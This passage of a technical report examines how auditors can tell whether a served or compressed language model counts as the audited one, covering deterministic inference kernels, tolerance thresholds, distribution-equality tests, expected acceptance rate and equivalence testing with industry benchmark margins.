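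In a separate speed test on the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after some work on attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, 34%, for a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. That mode also divides long prompts differently. SGLang processes at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so given two 6,000-token prompts, it normally takes all of the first and 2,192 tokens of the second. Where it cuts the second prompt therefore depends on the length of the first. The new mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

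In LMSYS's tests of 50 trials each, ordinary SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the new mode always produced one. At release, it did not cover models spread over more than two GPUs or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

### Matching bits on different chips

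Kernels of this kind give the same answer every time on one type of chip with one set of software, but the answer may differ on another chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong et al., 2026) gives two reasons. First, software libraries choose different kernels for different chips. In the paper, an automatic search for the fastest settings on three NVIDIA GPUs chose the same settings for all three on only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Second, the chips do their fastest multiplications on special units called tensor cores, which round intermediate sums differently from one generation to the next, and NVIDIA does not document how.

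ReproFuse, the system that Cooper and colleagues built, avoids both problems in a model's linear layers, which do most of its matrix multiplications. It uses the GPU's ordinary fused multiply-add instructions rather than the tensor cores. A published standard specifies the results of those instructions to the last bit. ReproFuse also chooses its settings based only on the matrices' shapes and adds partial sums in a fixed order. The weights stay in BF16, and the GPU converts them to FP32 as it reads them.

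Cooper and colleagues tested seven matrix multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA chips (A100, L40S and H100). ReproFuse produced bit-identical results on all three every time. They compared it with LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues that also stores weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32 but leaves the choice of kernel to NVIDIA's library. None of the seven LayerCast results matched on all three chips.

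They then ran three models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding. In ordinary BF16, the output differed between at least one pair of chips on 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark. With LayerCast, it differed on at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, no outputs differed in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and one problem differed in the twelfth. That difference came from attention, which ReproFuse leaves to the existing kernels. The H100's attention kernel gave slightly different results from the other chips' kernels, which changed the order of two tied tokens at one point in the answer.

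ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but its results are not always bit-identical across chips. The gap between the top two tokens' scores was bit-identical on the A100 and the L40S at 98.4% of the token positions that Cooper and colleagues compared, but only 9.6% matched between those chips and the H100. Nobody has yet shown that the method gives matching bits on chips from other manufacturers, and Cooper and colleagues call this an open problem.

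Their experiments also found a difference caused by the prompt rather than the chips. Llama-3.2's chat template inserts the current date into every prompt. When a series of test runs continued past midnight, the model received different text on the second day, and results differed on up to 37.6% of the problems that should have matched. A test for identical results between two versions has to hold the date constant as well as the kernels.

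### Do the bits have to match?

In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) argue that two runs can give the user the same answer without matching bit for bit, as long as rounding errors stay too small to change which token ranks first. Their system, HEAL, aims to keep the errors that small. They found that most of the error in BF16 comes from rounding one kernel's result to 16 bits before passing it to the next. HEAL stores the main part of such a number in one 16-bit value and the remainder in another, so that the fast 16-bit units can process both.

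Zhu and colleagues tested HEAL with 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions on two NVIDIA chips and one AMD chip. They counted how often a model's final answer differed from the one it gave in full FP32 on an H100. Answers differed on 8% to 17% of the questions in BF16, depending on the model, and on 0.06% to 0.10% with HEAL. HEAL took 70% to 120% longer than BF16 to generate each token. Running entirely in FP32 took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long as BF16.

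Cooper and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that there is "no safe precision short of exactness". They compared the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at 2.6 million positions. The first token was less than 1.11 times as likely as the second at about 1% of positions, and less than 1.001 times as likely at about one position in 10,000. Near-ties are rare but occur at every level of closeness, so making the rounding error ten times smaller makes changed tokens about ten times rarer but never rules them out.

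The results from HEAL fit this account better than they fit a sharp threshold. For Qwen3-8B, the share of changed answers was 9.70% in BF16, 4.90% in FP16, 0.06% with HEAL and 0.01% in FP32. The share falls as the error shrinks, with no obvious point at which the changes stop. Zhu and colleagues are still right that many users can tolerate the remaining changes. If 7 answers in 10,000 change, a benchmark score can move by at most 0.07 percentage points, which is too little to affect most audit findings. But someone who has to replay a particular answer in a legal dispute needs the computation to match bit for bit.

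Neither approach helps if the server uses ordinary BF16 kernels, as most do. An auditor can then recognise the audited model only with a tolerance wide enough for the variation those kernels cause.

### Setting a tolerance

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure how much the output of a provider's server differs from what the declared model would have produced. The auditor needs the weights, the provider's output and the seed, the number that determines the program's random choices.

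A model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, before these scores are turned into probabilities. Many programs sample by adding a random number to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the auditor's program adds the same random numbers as the provider's, so any disagreement comes from the logits. Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.40 for "have" and 5.30 for "know", but rounding on the provider's server put "know" slightly ahead. The provider's text contains "know", and the auditor records a difference of 0.10 for that token. When both pick the same token, the difference is zero.

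On the two models with 8 billion weights that Karvonen and colleagues tested, about 99% of tokens matched even when the provider used a different GPU or different software. About 92% matched when the provider ran a 4-bit version, so the auditor learns little from a few tokens and has to average over a batch of hundreds or thousands.

To set the cut-off, the auditor runs the audited weights on every combination of hardware and software it considers acceptable and scores the results. It then chooses the false-alarm rate it will tolerate and places the cut-off so that only that share of acceptable batches scores above it. Finally, it runs the versions it wants to catch and counts how many go undetected.

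The numbers in the following table are invented. An auditor has approved three set-ups and scored 1,000 batches of 1,000 tokens from them, along with batches from an 8-bit and a 4-bit copy.

| Cut-off for the average difference | Approved batches flagged | 8-bit batches that pass | 4-bit batches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.010 | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.015 | 0.1% | 80% | 2% |

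If the auditor picks 0.010 and checks a provider 100 times a month, a provider that does everything right gets about one false alarm a month. An 8-bit copy passes any single check 30% of the time, but it would pass ten independent checks in a row only about six times in a million. However, ten checks also give a provider with the right model about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

Now suppose the auditor approves a fourth set-up, a different program whose batches average 0.012. To keep false alarms on that program at 1%, the auditor has to raise the cut-off to perhaps 0.018, and nearly every 8-bit batch then passes. Each set-up the auditor accepts also makes it easier for versions it didn't mean to accept to pass.

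Karvonen and colleagues set their false-alarm rate at 1%. For practical use, they suggest a shortcut: making one deliberate change to a single reference set-up, such as rounding the KV cache to 8 bits, and treating the resulting difference as the most one will tolerate. The KV cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. With this shortcut, the auditor decides how much difference is acceptable instead of measuring how much approved machines vary.

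### Telling a recompiled model from a quantized one

A tolerance is useful only if changes of chip and software cause smaller differences than the changes the auditor wants to catch. Karvonen and colleagues measured both kinds of difference for three models. Their reference was each model in BF16, run on an NVIDIA H200 GPU with the serving program vLLM. The table gives the average difference per token from that reference. The versions in the first three rows all run the original weights at full 16-bit precision.

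| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set-up, run again | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Older GPU (A100) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| HuggingFace software instead of vLLM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| KV cache rounded to 8 bits | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the two smaller models, the table shows the order an auditor would hope for, with almost no difference from a new chip or program, a small one from 8-bit rounding and a larger one from 4-bit rounding. This order does not hold for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its original weights were further from the reference than the 4-bit copy when run in HuggingFace's software, and further than the 8-bit copy when run on an A100.

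The averages leave out tokens in a provider's text that the reference set-up could never have picked, because it discards very unlikely tokens before sampling. Such tokens made up 1.1% of the 4-bit copy's output and 0.2% of the HuggingFace run's, so a test that counts them may still distinguish the two.

To deal with this, Karvonen and colleagues excluded the HuggingFace runs of this model from the approved group. They say users can decide for themselves whether to accept a difference of that size as noise. Without those runs, the method separated the versions well. With 300-token batches, a 4-bit batch scored higher than an approved one 99.9% of the time. The 8-bit KV cache needed batches of about 3,000 tokens to reach 99.8%.

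Comparing internal values reveals a difference from far fewer tokens than comparing the tokens themselves. In a second method, the provider also sends a few numbers computed from the model's internal results at each token, and the auditor compares them with its own. This method detected the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens, again at least 99.9% of the time. But it requires the provider's cooperation, and it shows only that the declared model could have processed the text. A provider could produce the text some other way and run the declared model over it afterwards.

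In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues also tried the token method on five companies that offered Llama-3.1-8B to the public. They used greedy decoding, for which the auditor doesn't need the seed. Groq's output was close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's was about as far from it as the output of an 8-bit copy, which is what the company advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A large score is therefore a sign that something in the set-up has changed, and the auditor has to find out what.

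Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, tested whether an auditor can detect quantization without the seed or any internal values. In their method, SumMark, the auditor gives the provider an adapter that makes the model use words from a secret list slightly more often in the short reasoning summaries it shows alongside its answers. The auditor then counts those words. They define a model's identity as its family and size, so an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B is still Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tested separately whether a quantized copy's word counts would look unusual to an auditor who had used 16-bit summaries to set the cut-off for a 1% false-alarm rate.

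| Model | 8-bit copy flagged (maths) | 8-bit copy flagged (code) | 8-bit copy flagged (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 4% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.9% | 92% | 96% |

For the smallest model, the auditor mostly accepted the 8-bit copy as the 16-bit one. On code, it flagged the 8-bit copy 4% of the time, close to the 1% rate at which it would flag the 16-bit model itself. It flagged the 4-bit copy 34% of the time on maths, 41% on code and 79% on general questions. The high figures for the other models may overstate how noticeable quantization is in their ordinary text, because SumMark can train the adapter to respond differently when the weights are rounded.

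### Where this leaves an 8-bit copy

If the same computation must produce identical bits, an 8-bit copy is a different model. The audited weights also count as a different model on nearly any ordinary server, where the answer to a repeated request can change with the number of other users. Requiring matching bits makes sense only where the audit names the kernels and the chip, and everyone who relies on the audit is willing to use them and accept the loss of speed.

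If the auditor allows a tolerance, whether the 8-bit copy passes depends on the model and on what else the auditor has approved. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, an auditor with a few thousand tokens can accept every chip and program in the table and still exclude the 8-bit copy. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, any cut-off on the average difference that accepts the A100 also accepts the 8-bit copy. Using an 8-bit KV cache as a shortcut to set the limit would let the 8-bit copy pass, or put it right at the limit, for all three models.

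A recompiled model and an 8-bit copy can be equally far from the audited results for different reasons. More precise arithmetic brings the recompiled model's results back to the audited ones, as the FP32 experiments show, but it can't do this for the 8-bit copy because its weights are different numbers. An auditor with both files could run each in FP32 and attribute any remaining difference to the weights. By that standard, the 8-bit copy does a different computation, however small its score. The original weights with an 8-bit KV cache do the same computation with a lot of rounding error.

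Someone who sees only a hosted model's output can't run this check and has to go by the size of the difference. An auditor who publishes a tolerance for such users should therefore decide in advance whether an 8-bit copy should pass, and state the approved chips and programs, the number of tokens and the false-alarm rate along with the tolerance.

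## Same model means same outputs, within a stated margin

Most people who rely on an audit care about what a model does, not which bytes or kernels produce it. Under a behavioural definition, two versions are the same model if their outputs match closely enough. A re-split file, a losslessly compressed copy and the original weights on a new chip can all count as the audited model, with no special rule for each. A 4-bit build can count too, if the rounding changed its outputs only slightly. Customers of a hosted model can apply this definition using only prompts and answers.

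Requiring identical text would be too strict, because a model that samples its answers can produce different text each time. Developers usually recommend a temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks less likely tokens, such as 0.7 for Qwen3. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) found that at such settings the benchmark results of unquantized models vary by about 1% from run to run. They argue that a compressed model whose results stay within that variation is lossless for all practical purposes.

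Averaging over many runs removes most of the sampling noise but leaves any real loss in performance. Suppose the audited model answers 80% of questions correctly on average and a compressed copy answers 79%. In a single run of each, either could come out ahead, but over a few hundred runs the averages settle near 80% and 79%. Because enough runs can reveal even a small difference, a behavioural definition needs a margin, which is the largest difference from the audited model that the auditor declares acceptable before testing.

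### Same score, same answers or same distribution

The weakest version of the definition requires the same benchmark score. A stricter one requires the same result on each test item, and the strictest requires the same probability for every possible output.

Two models can have the same score and agree on very few questions. Suppose both get six out of ten. They might get the same six right, or one might get questions 1 to 6 right and the other questions 5 to 10, so they share only two correct answers. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, prove the general rule. If two models both have accuracy *a*, the share of questions that both get right can be anything from 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to *a*. This range is narrow when accuracy is high. At 95% accuracy, the share that both get right must be at least 90%.

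Churn is the share of test items on which two versions get different results, in either direction. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured it in 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one test. The median churn was 12.0%, while the median difference in score was 2.2 points. The scores were equal in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two versions got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, on a test with 198 questions, compression made 34 correct answers wrong and 34 wrong answers correct.

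| Source of the compressed models | Comparisons | Median churn | Median score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community builds of 2023-era models | 1,398 | 13.7% | 2.6 points |
| Red Hat's builds of Llama-3.1 | 309 | 4.8% | 0.9 points |

The newer builds changed about a third as many results, but churn was still about five times the score difference. Somebody chose to publish these comparisons, so they do not show how quantization behaves in general.

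Two compressed builds with similar average scores can also answer many problems differently. Singh made 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-7B with GPTQ and AWQ, the two rounding methods described earlier, using the same calibration text for both. On 1,000 school mathematics problems, their average scores were 0.58 points apart. On 17.7% of the problems, one build was right and the other wrong. Their answers differed on 28.7%, counting problems where both were wrong. Singh repeated the comparison with five random samples of calibration text for four models and two tests. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, which method scored higher depended on the sample.

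Under sampling, churn needs a baseline because two runs of the audited model also differ from each other. If a model gets a particular question right 90% of the time, then in two runs, one will be right and the other wrong 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An auditor who wants answers to match item by item should either use greedy decoding or compare the variant's churn with the churn between two runs of the audited model.

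The scoring software has to stay fixed as well. When Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, one 16-bit model's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

Requiring two versions to have the same output distribution avoids the baseline problem. A model's distribution stays the same from run to run even though its samples differ, so a model always matches itself exactly. Two versions with the same distribution also have the same average score on every test, including tests nobody has written yet, but it is difficult to check whether their distributions match.

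### Comparing distributions from text alone

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a way to check a hosted model using only its answers. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects answers from the hosted model and from a trusted copy of the published weights, using the same sampling settings for both. The auditor then tests the hypothesis that every possible answer to each prompt has the same probability under both models.

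Nobody can collect enough answers to estimate all those probabilities, so Gao and colleagues measure how similar the answers are by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose, for one prompt, the trusted copy writes "the cat sat down" and "the cat ran off", and the hosted model writes "a dog sat down" and "a dog ran down". If each word is one token, the trusted copy's two answers match at two positions and the hosted model's at three. The four pairs that take one answer from each side match at 2, 1, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 1.

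The test adds the two averages within each side and subtracts twice the average between sides, which here gives 2 + 3 − 2 = 3. If both sides were the same model, answers would be as similar between sides as within them, and the result would be about zero. Statisticians call this quantity the maximum mean discrepancy and the similarity measure a kernel, which is unrelated to the kernels that run on chips.

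To judge whether a result is large, the auditor can repeatedly pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recompute the number. If fewer than 5% of these splits give a result at least as large as the real one, the auditor rejects the hypothesis. Four answers are far too few for this test. Gao and colleagues used about ten answers per prompt and 20 to 25 prompts.

In simulations on five models, the test caught altered versions 77.4% of the time at the median. The alterations were 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, a watermark that changes word choice, and FP16 precision instead of FP32. It caught the FP16 versions much less often. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass over 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

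In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (hosted copies of four Llama models offered by nine companies) for less than a dollar per test. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the FP32 and the FP16 versions of Meta's weights, so they treated those two versions as the same model from the start. The test flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Providers may have changed their services since then.

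Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the test less reliable. For three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the test detected quantization less than 20% of the time, and usually close to the 5% rate at which it would flag the original. It did better on models with 70 billion weights, but detection fell to about 5% there too when only a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit copy. They also found that honest deployments of the same model could differ quite a lot.

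Gao and colleagues test for exact equality, with no margin, so the verdict depends on how much text the auditor collects. With ten answers per prompt, an 8-bit copy may pass. With enough answers, a sufficiently sensitive test will reject it, and will also reject the audited weights when an ordinary server runs them with different kernels. A rejection is evidence that something differs, but a model may pass only because the auditor collected too few answers.

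*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a later test that asks a hosted model for random digits or strings. Models are bad at randomness, and each is biased in its own way. Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare providers that offered the same open model through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts. The test was sensitive enough to distinguish the providers in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to differences in quantization and kernels. If every detectable difference counted as a new model, nearly every provider would be offering a different one.

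IRIS deliberately ignores changes of temperature, although they change the output distribution. It is meant to catch providers who substitute a cheaper model, and a provider that charges by the token gains nothing from changing the temperature. In one check, IRIS estimated that a substitute was answering 53% of requests after a real swap and 4% after a change of temperature alone. Gao and colleagues handle temperature by requesting the same setting from both sides. Both methods treat the same weights at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 as one model, so their working definition of the same model is one that gives the same outputs under the same settings.

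### Expected acceptance rate

An auditor with both sets of weights can compare the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from text. Helcig and colleagues propose a measure for this, the expected acceptance rate (EAR). At each position in a sample of text, it takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token and adds these up. It then averages over all N positions:

EAR = (1/N) × Σ over positions i, Σ over tokens k, of min(pᵢ(k), qᵢ(k))

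Here p is the original model's probability and q is the compressed model's. Helcig and colleagues include only the ten tokens with the highest probability under the original model, since the rest usually have almost none. The table shows the calculation for one position with three possible tokens, using invented numbers.

| Next token | Original | Compressed | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
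| know | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| have | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| need | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.96** |

The overlap at this position is 0.96, so if the two models share their random numbers in the best possible way, they will pick the same token 96% of the time. The remaining 0.04 is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any one event. Here that event is "the next token is *have* or *need*", which has a probability of 0.50 under the original model and 0.54 under the compressed one. Greedy decoding would pick "know" from the original and "have" from the compressed model.

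Helcig and colleagues searched for the fewest bits per weight that met each of two targets. The score target required the compressed model to keep, on average, at least 99% of the original's benchmark scores. The distribution target required an EAR of 0.985 to 0.99, depending on the model.

| Model | Bits per weight to keep the scores | Bits per weight to meet the EAR target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 5.70 |
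| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 5.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 6.55 |

The averages are not whole numbers because the method gives different layers different numbers of bits. For Qwen3.5-27B, the averages exclude some layers that stayed in BF16. Keeping the scores took as few as 3.3 bits on average, while matching the distribution took 5 to 6.6. Stronger rounding methods did not close this gap. Two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.3-70B kept 99.9% and 99.5% of the scores, but their EARs were only 0.954 and 0.962.

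How closely a quantized model's outputs match the original's depends on where the quantization steps are placed as well as on the number of bits. Many formats centre the steps on zero, which leaves some unused if the weights cover an uneven range, such as −0.8 to 1.2. Llama-3.1-8B reached an EAR of 0.99 at 5.5 bits when the steps were shifted to fit the actual range, but needed 7.0 bits when they were centred on zero.

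The extra closeness affected running cost. Helcig and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3-8B on 1,319 mathematics problems and counted the tokens each used for reasoning before answering. The version that met only the score target used 2.2% more of these tokens than the original, which made it more expensive to run, while the version that met the EAR target used no more than the original. They also fed the original's answers to the EAR version one token at a time, and its most likely token matched the original's at 98.1% of 6,531 positions. The mismatches were small changes of wording and punctuation, with no factual errors.

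EAR can miss important differences between versions. Because it is an average, a value of 0.99 could mean a 1% difference at every position, or no difference at 99% of positions and a complete change at the rest. It also depends on the text used to measure it, so a version could match the original on Wikipedia articles but not on medical questions. Finally, it measures one token at a time, and small differences can add up over a long response.

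### Why finding no difference isn't enough

When developers say that a compressed model is as good as the original, they usually mean that its score is close to the original's or that a statistical test found no significant difference. A test can miss a real difference because its sample was too small.

Suppose the original gets 74 of 100 questions right and the compressed copy gets 70, because compression broke nine answers and fixed five. If breaking and fixing were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would happen about 40% of the time, so a standard test would find no significant difference. But the 90% confidence interval for the true difference runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 2, so the copy could be as good as the original or much worse. A developer can make a finding of no significant difference more likely by testing on fewer questions.

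In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the copy differs from the original by at least a stated margin. Singh uses the standard version, two one-sided tests. The auditor first declares the margin, say 2 points. One test checks whether the data rule out the copy being worse by 2 points or more, and the other checks whether they rule out its being better by that much. The copy passes only if the data rule out both, each at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −2 and +2.

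The 100-question test falls far short of passing. With 2,500 questions and the same 14% churn, the interval would extend about 1.2 points either side of the measured difference. The copy would pass with a measured loss of 0.5 points, which gives an interval from −1.7 to +0.7. It would fail with a measured loss of 1 point, which gives −2.2 to +0.2, even though 1 point is less than the margin.

The upper limit matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a variant is the same model, because a large gain suggests that somebody has trained it further. If only a loss matters, the auditor can run just the test for a loss.

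### How many questions a margin takes

On each question, the difference between the two versions is −1 if compression broke the answer, +1 if it fixed it and 0 if nothing changed. If breaks and fixes balance on average, the variance of this number equals the churn. Singh therefore calculates the number of questions as

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √churn ÷ margin)²

The 1.645 sets the risk of wrongly passing a copy at 5%, and the 0.842 is meant to give a truly equal copy an 80% chance of passing. Their sum is 2.487. Typical churn in Singh's data was 14% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The square root of 0.14 is 0.374, and 2.487 × 0.374 ÷ 0.02 is 46.5. Squaring that gives 2,164 questions for a 2-point margin. A 1-point margin takes four times as many.

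The formula gives too few questions for an 80% chance of passing both tests. At 2,164 questions, the margin is 2.49 standard errors. To pass both tests, the measured difference has to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin on each side, so it must fall within 0.84 standard errors of zero. An equal copy does this only 60% of the time, although it has an 80% chance of passing each test on its own. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula gives an 80% chance of passing both.

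| Margin | Questions, by Singh's formula | Questions for an 80% chance of passing both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 962 | about 1,330 |
| 2 points | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| 1 point | 8,656 | about 12,000 |

Both columns apply when the two versions are exactly equal on average. If the copy is really 1 point worse, only 1 point of a 2-point margin is left, and the test needs about 8,700 questions. If it is really 2 points worse, it should not pass, and no number of questions will make it pass reliably.

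The number of questions needed depends more on churn than on the test's difficulty. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is harder than MMLU, but its typical churn was only 4.8%, so Singh's formula gives 749 questions, compared with 2,164 for MMLU. Giving both versions the same questions also reduces the number. If the auditor treated the two runs as unrelated samples, MMLU would require 7,727 questions.

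Many common tests are too small for a tight margin. HumanEval+, which Patodiya used to find broken builds, has only 164 problems. If its churn were also 14%, the smallest margin under Singh's formula would be about 7 points. That is enough to detect a build that solves nothing, but not to show that a 4-bit build programs as well as the original. The formula covers only items that are either right or wrong. For graded outputs, such as a summary with a quality score, the auditor has to measure how much the grades vary and use that in place of churn.

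### What published claims report

Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original or nearly so. They came from papers on compression methods, official model pages and vendors' documentation. None had a margin set in advance. Ten were stated only in words such as "negligible", and the other six included a number calculated from the results. Item-by-item results were not released for any of the tests behind the claims, so nobody else could calculate the churn or run an equivalence test.

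The claims could still be true, and most of the evaluations were large enough. Five reported too little to assess. Of the other eleven, ten had enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula, using typical churn from the 1,707 comparisons. The original GPTQ paper had 1,838 questions and needed 2,010, though it would pass if its churn were slightly lower than Singh assumed. Missing margins and missing item-by-item results were more common problems than too few questions. Item-by-item results for a few thousand questions fit in a file of a few megabytes.

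The wider set of 1,707 comparisons looks worse, partly because many of them are small subtests. Singh ran both kinds of test on each, with a 2-point margin for equivalence. For the community builds, 4.9% of comparisons showed equivalence, 26.5% showed a difference and 69.2% showed neither. For Red Hat's builds, the figures were 17.2%, 6.1% and 77.7%. Each set adds up to slightly more than 100% because a comparison counts as both equivalent and different when the difference is real but smaller than 2 points. In most comparisons, the published results were not enough to tell whether compression had changed the score by more than 2 points.

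### Thresholds that companies use

MLPerf Inference, a set of speed tests run by the industry group MLCommons, has to define when two models count as the same, because a chip maker could otherwise win easily by running a smaller or more heavily rounded model. AIwire (2025) reports that each test fixes the model version, the input data and the accuracy required. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, companies in the "closed" division must use the same model as the reference version, while the "open" division also allows retraining or a different model. Companies in the closed division may quantize the model if it meets the accuracy target.

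MLCommons (2026) set the following targets for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, in version 6.0 of the tests.

| Test | Attempts per question | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 8 | 82.92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5 | 74.95% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 3 | 84.68% |

MLCommons set these targets by running the reference version several times to get a reliable threshold. Its announcement does not include how far the targets are below the reference's average score. The gap matters because a perfect copy would fail about half the time if a target were equal to the reference's true average. On AIME 2024, eight attempts at each of the 30 problems give 240 answers, and the target amounts to 199 correct. With so few answers, the standard error from sampling alone could be as much as 2.4 points.

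The targets are also minimums, so a version that scores far above the reference would pass. For a separate summarization task, MLCommons requires the average output length to be no more than 10% above or below the reference's. This catches a version that saves time by writing shorter answers, but it would not catch the 2% to 3% growth in reasoning that Helcig and colleagues found.

Older MLPerf tests set the margin as a percentage of the reference score. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists results for DLRMv2, a recommendation model, at both 99% and 99.9% of the reference accuracy. Speeds are lower at 99.9%, so customers can weigh accuracy against speed.

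Some model makers run their own checks on companies that host their models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, released the Kimi Vendor Verifier after users complained that Kimi K2 Thinking scored differently from one host to another. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of those cases to wrong sampling settings, but also reports that differences between hosts were widespread. The verifier first checks that the host enforces the right settings, then runs five tests covering reading text in images, answering questions about images, competition mathematics, requests to outside tools and programming. The mathematics test produces long answers, which Moonshot AI says reveal quantization damage and KV cache bugs that short tests miss.

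Moonshot AI publishes its own service's scores for comparison, such as 98.4 on the mathematics test (averaged over 32 attempts) and 91.0 on reading text in images. It does not say how far below these scores a host may fall, so someone whose host scores 96 on the mathematics test has to decide for themselves whether it is running the same model.

A model that can use tools has to decide, for each user request, whether to answer directly or call a tool such as a search engine. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a rough pass mark of 0.73 for how closely a host's decisions match those of Moonshot AI's own service. The measure is the F1 score, which is twice the number of requests on which both call a tool, divided by the total number of calls from both. If each calls a tool on 50 of 100 requests, and 37 of those requests are the same, the F1 score is 0.74. The host passes, although the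 two made different decisions on 26 of the 100 requests.

Even Moonshot AI's own service would not match itself perfectly, because the test uses a temperature of 1.0 and some decisions change from run to run. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* listed the company's own faster endpoint only as "73% or more", with 1,984 tool calls against 1,958 from the standard endpoint. For an earlier version of Kimi K2, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* also reports slightly different counts from the two official endpoints, 1,286 and 1,301. The pass mark probably reflects roughly how much the official service varies. Moonshot AI also checks whether each tool call follows the required format. The official endpoints made no errors on that check, so run-to-run variation does not excuse a host's format errors.

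### What could justify a margin

Most of these numbers are based on how much the original model varies. Helcig and colleagues chose 99% of the original's score because unquantized models vary by about 1%, MLCommons used repeated reference runs, and Moonshot AI's mark seems to have a similar basis. Such a margin is easy to defend as fair because it does not fail a version for something the original also does. But passing shows only that any difference is hard to notice in one run, and such a difference could still be harmful. Noisier tests also have wider margins, which makes them easier to pass.

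The argument works less well for EAR. A model compared with itself has an EAR of 1 however much its answers vary, so sampling noise cannot justify a target of 0.99. It would be better to base the target, like the tolerances for rounding error, on the EAR between runs of the audited weights on two chips or programs that the auditor already accepts.

Singh's 2-point margin is a default chosen before the analysis, and Singh leaves each evaluator to declare what difference is immaterial. Evaluators can often use the audit to decide. If a hospital requires a score of at least 80% on a medical test and the audited model scored 86%, a variant could lose 3 points and still meet the requirement. If the audited model scored 81%, a 2-point margin would admit a variant that scored below 80%. The margin should be smaller than the gap between the audited result and the result at which someone would decide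 differently.

Each test also needs its own margin, because a good average can include a large drop on one test. In Helcig and colleagues' results, a uniform 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B kept 97.6% of the original's scores on average. It was within 2 points of the original on six of the seven tests, but its MMLU score fell from 71.2 to 60.0. The version that met the EAR target also lost 2.3 points on MMLU, although that may be partly noise. A margin on these scores would not cover refusals of harmful requests, which need their own test and margin.

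A margin also lets small differences add up across versions. Suppose the margin is 2 points, and an audited model scores 84%, an 8-bit build of it 82.5%, a 4-bit build 81% and a patched 4-bit build 79.5%. Each build is within the margin of the one before, but the last is 4.5 points below the audited model. Anyone who uses a margin should therefore test every variant against the audited model, so somebody has to keep the audited weights, or at least their item-by-item results, for as long as people rely on the audit.

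## How laws decide when a changed model is a new one

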